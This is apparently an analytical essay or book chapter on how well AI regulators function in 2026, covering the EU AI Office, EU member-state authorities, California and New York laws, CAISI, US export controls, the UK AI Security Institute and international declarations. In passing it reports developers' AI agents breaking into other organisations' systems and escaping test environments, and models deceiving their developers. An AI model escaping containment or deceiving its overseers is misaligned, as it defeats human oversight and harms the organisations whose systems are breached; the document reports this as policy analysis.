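In a 2007 article, Martino Maggetti, another political scientist, studied how independent European regulators were in practice. He looked at how often people move between the regulator and the ministry or the industry, how often the two sides meet, and who really influences the regulator's budget and organisation. He found that independence in law was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age also mattered, which is a reason for caution about AI, where every agency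 is new.

Maggetti's questions need care when applied to AI, because most people who understand advanced models have worked for the companies that build them. One of the first recruits to the EU's AI safety unit came from Google, and senior people at Britain's institute came from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A regulator that refused to hire such people would look more independent but know less about the models. Staff who leave to join a company they have just inspected are more worrying, because they may have been lenient with a future employer.

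### The EU AI Office since August

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most advanced models have had to assess and reduce severe risks since August 2025, but the office could not enforce this until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information and access to a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

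OpenAI's revenue in one quarter of 2026 was $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year at that pace. The largest possible fine would therefore be about $800 million, or 11 days' revenue. That is roughly 15 times the AI Office's budget, which Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put at €46.5 million in 2025.

Published counts of the office's staff vary, mostly because they cover different groups of people.

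| Group | Staff | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI Office | More than 125 | Autumn 2025 |
| Whole AI Office | More than 140 | Before August 2026 |
| AI safety unit | More than 40 | Before August 2026 |
| Staff who evaluate models | 36 | July 2026 |
| Safety unit and compliance unit together | 71 | August 2026 |
| Extra posts expected in those two units | About 40 | During 2027 |

The pre-August figures for the office and its safety unit come from a parliamentary answer reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, which adds that most of the safety unit has a technical background. The count of evaluators comes from Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and the last two rows come from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. McNeil's (2026) *Brussels responds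 to explosion of AI risks with a new team* describes a team of 38 as additional to the existing office, but the other counts suggest that most of those 38 already worked there.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has argued that the safety and compliance units need at least 200 people. They have about 36 per cent of that number now, and would have about 56 per cent if the Commission filled every post planned for 2027.

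Pay is part of the difficulty. The office advertised salaries of between $55,000 and $120,000, lightly taxed, when technical staff at leading AI companies could earn seven figures. Transformer also found that recruits had to be EU citizens, that hiring took several months, and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still vacant the following autumn. By August 2026 the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor. A European Commission press release, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), announced a panel of 60 outside experts in June. The panel should help, but part-time advisers can't replace staff who follow one company for months.

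The office would do badly on several of Gilardi's questions because it isn't a separate agency. Its officials work within the Commission's technology department, whose political head, Henna Virkkunen, is also responsible for helping European technology companies grow. A New York Times investigation, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the implementation of the AI Act. Fines on American technology companies have angered President Trump, so a decision against OpenAI could become a trade dispute. Politicians would therefore have a motive and a way to interfere in a case, though none of this proves that they have done so.

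### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The office took its first formal step in August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office required leading developers to provide information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Virkkunen didn't name the companies.

By October the office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This is slight evidence that the office works, because somebody there read the documents closely enough to find them inadequate. Gujarat's regulator didn't read most of its audit reports that closely. Virkkunen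 told the expert panel that in its first requests the office had asked, among other things, whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. In its first four months of enforcement, the office had asked questions and rejected some answers, but had not publicly opened a case against either company.

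An investigation would have to show that the AI Act covers the incidents, which some lawyers doubt. The Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. But the Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to deal with severe risks that may arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exclusion for pre-market work also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act's definition of such testing seems to describe planned trials, and nobody planned for these agents to reach the internet.

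If the lawyers are right, the EU's main law on advanced AI doesn't cover the kind of accident that did most to change companies' behaviour in 2026. The office's staff could then do their jobs perfectly and still miss the danger, which is the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell describe. Fixing that would take a court ruling or an amendment, not more staff.

The Commission says it prefers to start with private technical discussions with companies and use its formal powers when those fail. It writes in its explanation of the new powers that "in one important way, nothing changes in August." America's nuclear regulator seldom had to step in once the industry knew that it could, so private talks may be effective, but they may also be a comfortable way to avoid confrontation. An outsider could tell which if the office published how many discussions it had held, how many had led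 a company to change something, and how many it had abandoned for a formal demand.

The record so far looks more like premature load bearing than mimicry. The law gave the office more than 100 responsibilities, and its safety unit of about 40 people has to understand models from companies with thousands of engineers. Voss, who supports strong enforcement, said this autumn that it was "not on the level" he would like. An office that only imitated regulation would probably have accepted the voluntary documents and announced that cooperation was going well. But overload and pretence can become hard to tell apart over time, because staff who can't do all their tasks are tempted to do the ones that are easiest to report.

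### Member states that had nobody to name

Most AI products fall outside the AI Office's remit, and national authorities are supposed to check them. Each of the 27 member states had to name two kinds of authority by 2 August 2025. A market surveillance authority checks products and can act against unlawful ones, while a notifying authority approves the private organisations that certify products.

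A week before the deadline, *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most governments were behind schedule, and ECO's *Portugal is not alone* counted seven that had appointed an AI regulator. The board on which all the governments sit postponed its September meeting until late October because of the delays. In March 2026 the Commission listed eight national contact points, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). By 17 June, the Future of Life Institute found that nine states had named both authorities, twelve had partly done so, and six had named neither.

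All 27 governments have completed an easier task, which was to list the public bodies that protect fundamental rights and may ask to see documents about risky AI systems. Belgium listed 20 and Austria 19, although in June neither had named an authority to check the systems themselves. Listing an existing ombudsman costs a government nothing, whereas a market surveillance authority needs inspectors, a budget and usually a new law.

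Naming an authority is also weak evidence of function. Hungary is among the nine states that met both requirements, but its market surveillance authority is the minister for enterprise development. The AI Act requires these authorities to act independently and without bias, which may be hard for a minister whose job is to promote business. Spain is in the middle group, below Hungary, because its notifying authority was still a proposal, even though it set up a specialised AI supervisory agency in 2023.

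Ireland and Finland gave the work to existing regulators, with Ireland naming 15. This spreads AI expertise thinly, but a medicines inspector already knows how a hospital works and has legal powers that companies are used to. A new AI agency would have to build that knowledge and authority from nothing.

The delays have had little effect on the dangers that AI safety frameworks address, since the AI Office alone supervises the models. They have also mattered less for other products than they would have under the original timetable, because the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, and until August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The postponement can be sensible if governments use the time to hire inspectors, since giving inspectors responsibility for rules before hiring them is how premature load bearing starts. It could also be seen as a way to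 remove the reason for a deadline that governments had missed. The Commission can begin legal proceedings against a state that names no authority, as it warned in *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*. Whether it does so against the last few states without one will be some indication of how seriously it takes the new deadlines.

### California and New York

Under California's SB 53, the state's attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its own safety framework and seek up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

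SB 53 gives California officials no right to test a model, so Northfield could refuse to let them test Alder without violating it. Officials depend on what Northfield publishes, what it reports and what its employees reveal. The $1 million fine is also small, since OpenAI would earn that much in about 20 minutes at its 2026 pace. Bad publicity or private lawsuits that used the state's findings would probably cost a company more.

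In the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, an attorney general would have to prove that the company had broken an ambiguous clause in its framework. A court could settle what the clause meant, but that would show developers' lawyers that a vague framework is safer than a precise one, since the law punishes a company for breaking promises that the company itself chooses. Supporters of the law can fairly reply that before 2026 a company could break its framework without any legal consequence.

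The Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with wildfires, floods and earthquakes, but it now also receives reports about AI models that deceive their developers. From 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year. If the first summary explains what went wrong and which kinds of safeguard failed, that would suggest to outsiders that someone in the office understood the reports. They couldn't tell this from a count of incidents alone.

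New York's RAISE Act allows slightly higher penalties, up to $3 million for a repeated violation. Its more interesting feature is a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office will start without AI expertise, but the department has examined large, secretive companies for years and knows how to write rules for them, so the office may become effective sooner than a new agency would.

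### Two branches of one American department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American government's institute for testing AI models. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. CAISI has published evaluations of models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it can't order a developer to change anything. American companies give it access to their models by agreement.

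Another part of the Commerce Department had far more power over models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary arrangement in which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it imposed no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the department used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic put them back on the market on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare, an American legal publication, argued in October that this amounted to a licensing system.

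This is almost the reverse of isomorphic mimicry. The US government had no AI regulator, published thresholds or formal licence, yet it took two leading models off the market, which no AI safety institute has the power to do. Large AI companies can no longer assume that the government is unable to stop a launch.

Besides having power over launches, a regulator should find real risks and leave companies safer than before. To judge whether the Commerce Department did this, an outsider would need to know what evidence led to the order, whether CAISI or anyone else had tested the models, and what Anthropic changed before 1 July. If Anthropic fixed a dangerous weakness in those 19 days, the episode was a rough form of regulation. If the models came back unchanged after a negotiation, companies may have learned mainly to stay on good terms with officials. The Information reported in early November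 that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing arrangement, so the public can't tell which of these happened.

A regulator's published criteria let a developer build the right safeguards before an official complains, and its written reasons let a court or a later government check whether its decision made sense. Export controls are poorly suited to some dangers. They were designed to keep technology away from foreign rivals, so they offer little help against a model that misbehaves on its developer's own computers.

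The department's technical staff therefore can't compel a company to act, though other officials in the department can. In a working system, a bad test result at CAISI would lead to a decision by an official with the authority to delay a release, under rules that companies could read in advance.

### Britain's institute has the staff but not the law

Britain's AI Security Institute started in 2023 with £100 million, about twice the budget of the AI Office. By August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them technical staff. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people. Comparing those 40 with the institute's technical staff is more accurate than comparing total staff, because the AI Office also promotes innovation and robotics, while many at the British institute work only on advanced models.

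The institute hired faster because ministers freed it from many of the usual rules. It can pay more than ordinary civil service rates and recruit people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that it was set up to act like "great startups within government". At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025.

If Northfield refused to give the institute access to Alder, the institute could only say so publicly, and it might not want to, because it will need Northfield's cooperation with the next model. A developer can also accept a test and ignore the result. The institute's critical findings about Astra, for example, came out when customers were already using the model.

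The institute's lack of legal power has some advantages. Companies may be franker with a laboratory than with an inspector who could fine them, and the institute can choose its own research instead of carrying out duties set by parliament. That has protected it from premature load bearing, which means being given tasks before it has the capacity to do them. But it is part of a government department, so ministers can redirect it easily. In February 2025 they changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security.

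Still, the institute clearly serves a function. It builds difficult tests, publishes results that embarrass developers, and has examined a serious failure in its own testing. But any consequences for developers depend on their own goodwill.

| Body | Can it compel a company? | People and money | Formal position | What it has done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes, with demands for information and access, fines and recalls | Over 140 staff, over 40 of them on safety; €46.5 million | Part of the European Commission | Sent formal requests, and rejected voluntary documents as insufficient |
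| California | Yes, through the courts, for up to $1 million per violation | Existing legal and emergency staff | Elected attorney general | Receives incident reports |
| New York | From January 2027, for up to $3 million | New office in an established regulator | Part of the state government | Not yet in force |
| CAISI | No | A unit of the national standards agency | Part of the Commerce Department | Evaluated models |
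| US export controls | Yes, by blocking a model | Existing export officials | Under a minister the president can dismiss | Forced two Anthropic models off the market for 19 days |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | About 250 staff, 90 of them technical; £100 million at its start | Part of a government department | Tested models and published critical results |

No body in the table combines strong powers, enough technical staff and real independence from politicians. The EU could get closest by hiring more technical staff, and Britain by passing a law that grants stronger powers. Hiring may prove harder, because parliament can grant powers quickly but can't legislate to make 90 specialists available.

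### Institutes and laws that cross borders

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in November 2023, and others soon followed. A year later, nine countries and the EU formed an international network. Several governments also wrote laws that sort AI systems by risk, as the EU's does. South Korea passed one in December 2024, and Kazakhstan and Vietnam did so in late 2025.

Governments can use similar wording while doing different things. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which terms appear within 15 words of each other in official texts from the EU, the United States and China. All three sets of texts discuss safety and risk. In the EU texts, the most influential terms include "conformity assessment" and "notified body", which come from product certification. The American texts connect risk to sectors such as education, employment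 and finance. In the Chinese texts, the central terms concern generated content and labelling, and the word for safety, which also means security, appears near "stability".

The analysis covers documents, so it can't show what officials do, and its results depend on which documents the researchers chose. But it suggests that borrowing laws can be dangerous. A country that copies the EU's law also copies its reliance on certifiers and on an authority to approve them. In June 2026 most EU members hadn't finished naming these authorities, so a poorer country with fewer inspectors could easily end up with AI systems that are certified without being checked.

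South Korea, India and Kenya have taken part in the spread in quite different ways. The figures in the table describe their early arrangements.

| | South Korea | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | An institute that tests models and does research, and a law that a ministry enforces | A national hub that coordinates research at universities and other partners, with no power to enforce rules | A seat in the international network, without an institute of its own when it joined |
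| Staff | Plans for about 30 at the institute | Spread among the partners | Officials and researchers who had other jobs |
| Activity | Joint tests with other institutes; law in force since January 2026 | Projects on subjects such as deepfakes and bias | Tests of AI models in Kiswahili |

South Korea's AI law requires developers of very large models to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life. But the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which OpenAI would earn in under half a minute, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That could be mimicry, or a reasonable way to let a new system make its early mistakes while the consequences are small. In 2027, a government that had used the year to learn should publish clearer guidance, hire people and begin to penalise companies that ignore the law, whereas one that wanted only the appearance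 of a law would extend the grace period and report how many companies had attended its briefings.

In January 2025, India's government announced an institute that works through existing universities and research groups, rather than a small copy of the British institute. Many of its projects concern harms that Indians already face, such as deepfakes. This is closer to starting from a local problem, as Pritchett and colleagues recommend. But when a dozen partners each do a little, it may be hard to find anyone who could test a frontier model in the week before its launch.

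Kenya's researchers have done useful work for a network of institutes, although the country looked like a plain case of mimicry when it joined in 2024, before it had an institute of its own. When the network tested two AI models in ten languages in 2025, the Kenyan researchers did the work in Kiswahili. The tests found that the models' safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. Few people at the British or American institutes could have checked the Kiswahili answers, and Kenya did not need a large laboratory to do so.

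Kenya could build on that success step by step, taking on larger tasks such as testing whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice in Kiswahili and then persuading the developer to fix the faults it finds. Asking Kenya now to decide whether the next American model can help someone build a weapon would be premature load bearing, and would probably produce a report that repeats what the developer said.

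Youth explains most of these institutions better than pretence does, because they are only two or three years old and some already do modest work that other people use. Mimicry becomes more likely where a government keeps adding councils and strategies while the number of people doing tests stays the same. An outsider can check this by asking each institute for its last three test reports and the name of someone who acted on them.

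### Do international declarations change anything?

In *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that international AI governance suffers from too many statements. By 2019, researchers had counted 84 documents of AI ethics principles. In November 2023, 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Statements followed at summits in Seoul and Paris, and in February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations endorsed another in New Delhi.

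Floridi compares issuing declarations without any means of enforcement to printing money. One declaration may set an agenda, and a second may reinforce it, but if governments keep issuing them, each has less influence than the last, and people stop believing that the next will matter. He also thinks empty declarations do harm, because they make people feel protected and so reduce the pressure for real rules.

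Floridi objects to non-binding texts that take the place of law, but not to those that prepare the way for it, as decades of voluntary data protection principles did for the EU's privacy regulation. He suggests four signs for telling the two apart during negotiations: a date for review or expiry, a stated path to a binding agreement, specific duties for named parties, and monitoring or reporting. A text with none of these is almost certainly a substitute for law. He judges that most of the summit declarations are substitutes, and that the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, may be an exception because members already review one another's policies.

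His argument has the merit of being possible to disprove. Floridi says it would fail if successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely.

The claim that international declarations have no effect is too strong, and the Seoul summit is a partial counterexample. Besides the ministers' statement, it produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which had at least two of Floridi's signs: specific duties for named companies and a form of public reporting. More companies then published frameworks, and California and New York made them compulsory. This sequence doesn't prove that the commitments caused the later changes, because three leading developers already had frameworks before Seoul and the two states might have legislated anyway.

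The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, also opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty is weak because it sets no fines and gives governments considerable freedom over how to apply it to private companies. But it is legally binding, and it grew out of years of non-binding work.

Governments also sometimes act as if the words of a declaration matter. Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration in February 2025, at the risk of annoying the hosts, which suggests they thought signing would have some consequences.

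Floridi's narrower point holds up better. The texts that led to action set specific tasks and deadlines for specific people. The broad statements of principle that most governments signed are much harder to link to anything a developer later did. No one has measured whether each new declaration weakens the others, so the comparison with inflation is still a metaphor.

His fear that declarations lull the public looks doubtful after the summer of 2026. When agents escaped from test environments, Finland and Norway proposed an international body to monitor AI safety instead of relying on the New Delhi text. Uuk reports that 20 other countries signed up to the idea and that the EU backed it despite American opposition. In November, the EU was still hoping for a global agreement (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

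Floridi considers nuclear weapons the closest precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, twelve years after the first bombs, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. AI diplomacy is still early by that timetable. But AI models improve within months, so an agreement that took until 2035 might govern systems that nobody still used.

Floridi's four signs would be a good first test of the Finnish and Norwegian proposal once governments have a draft. The next test, as with Northfield, would be whether the new body's inspectors can visit a developer and read the logs after the developer's agents break into a company in another country, or whether the body can only ask the developer's own government for a summary.
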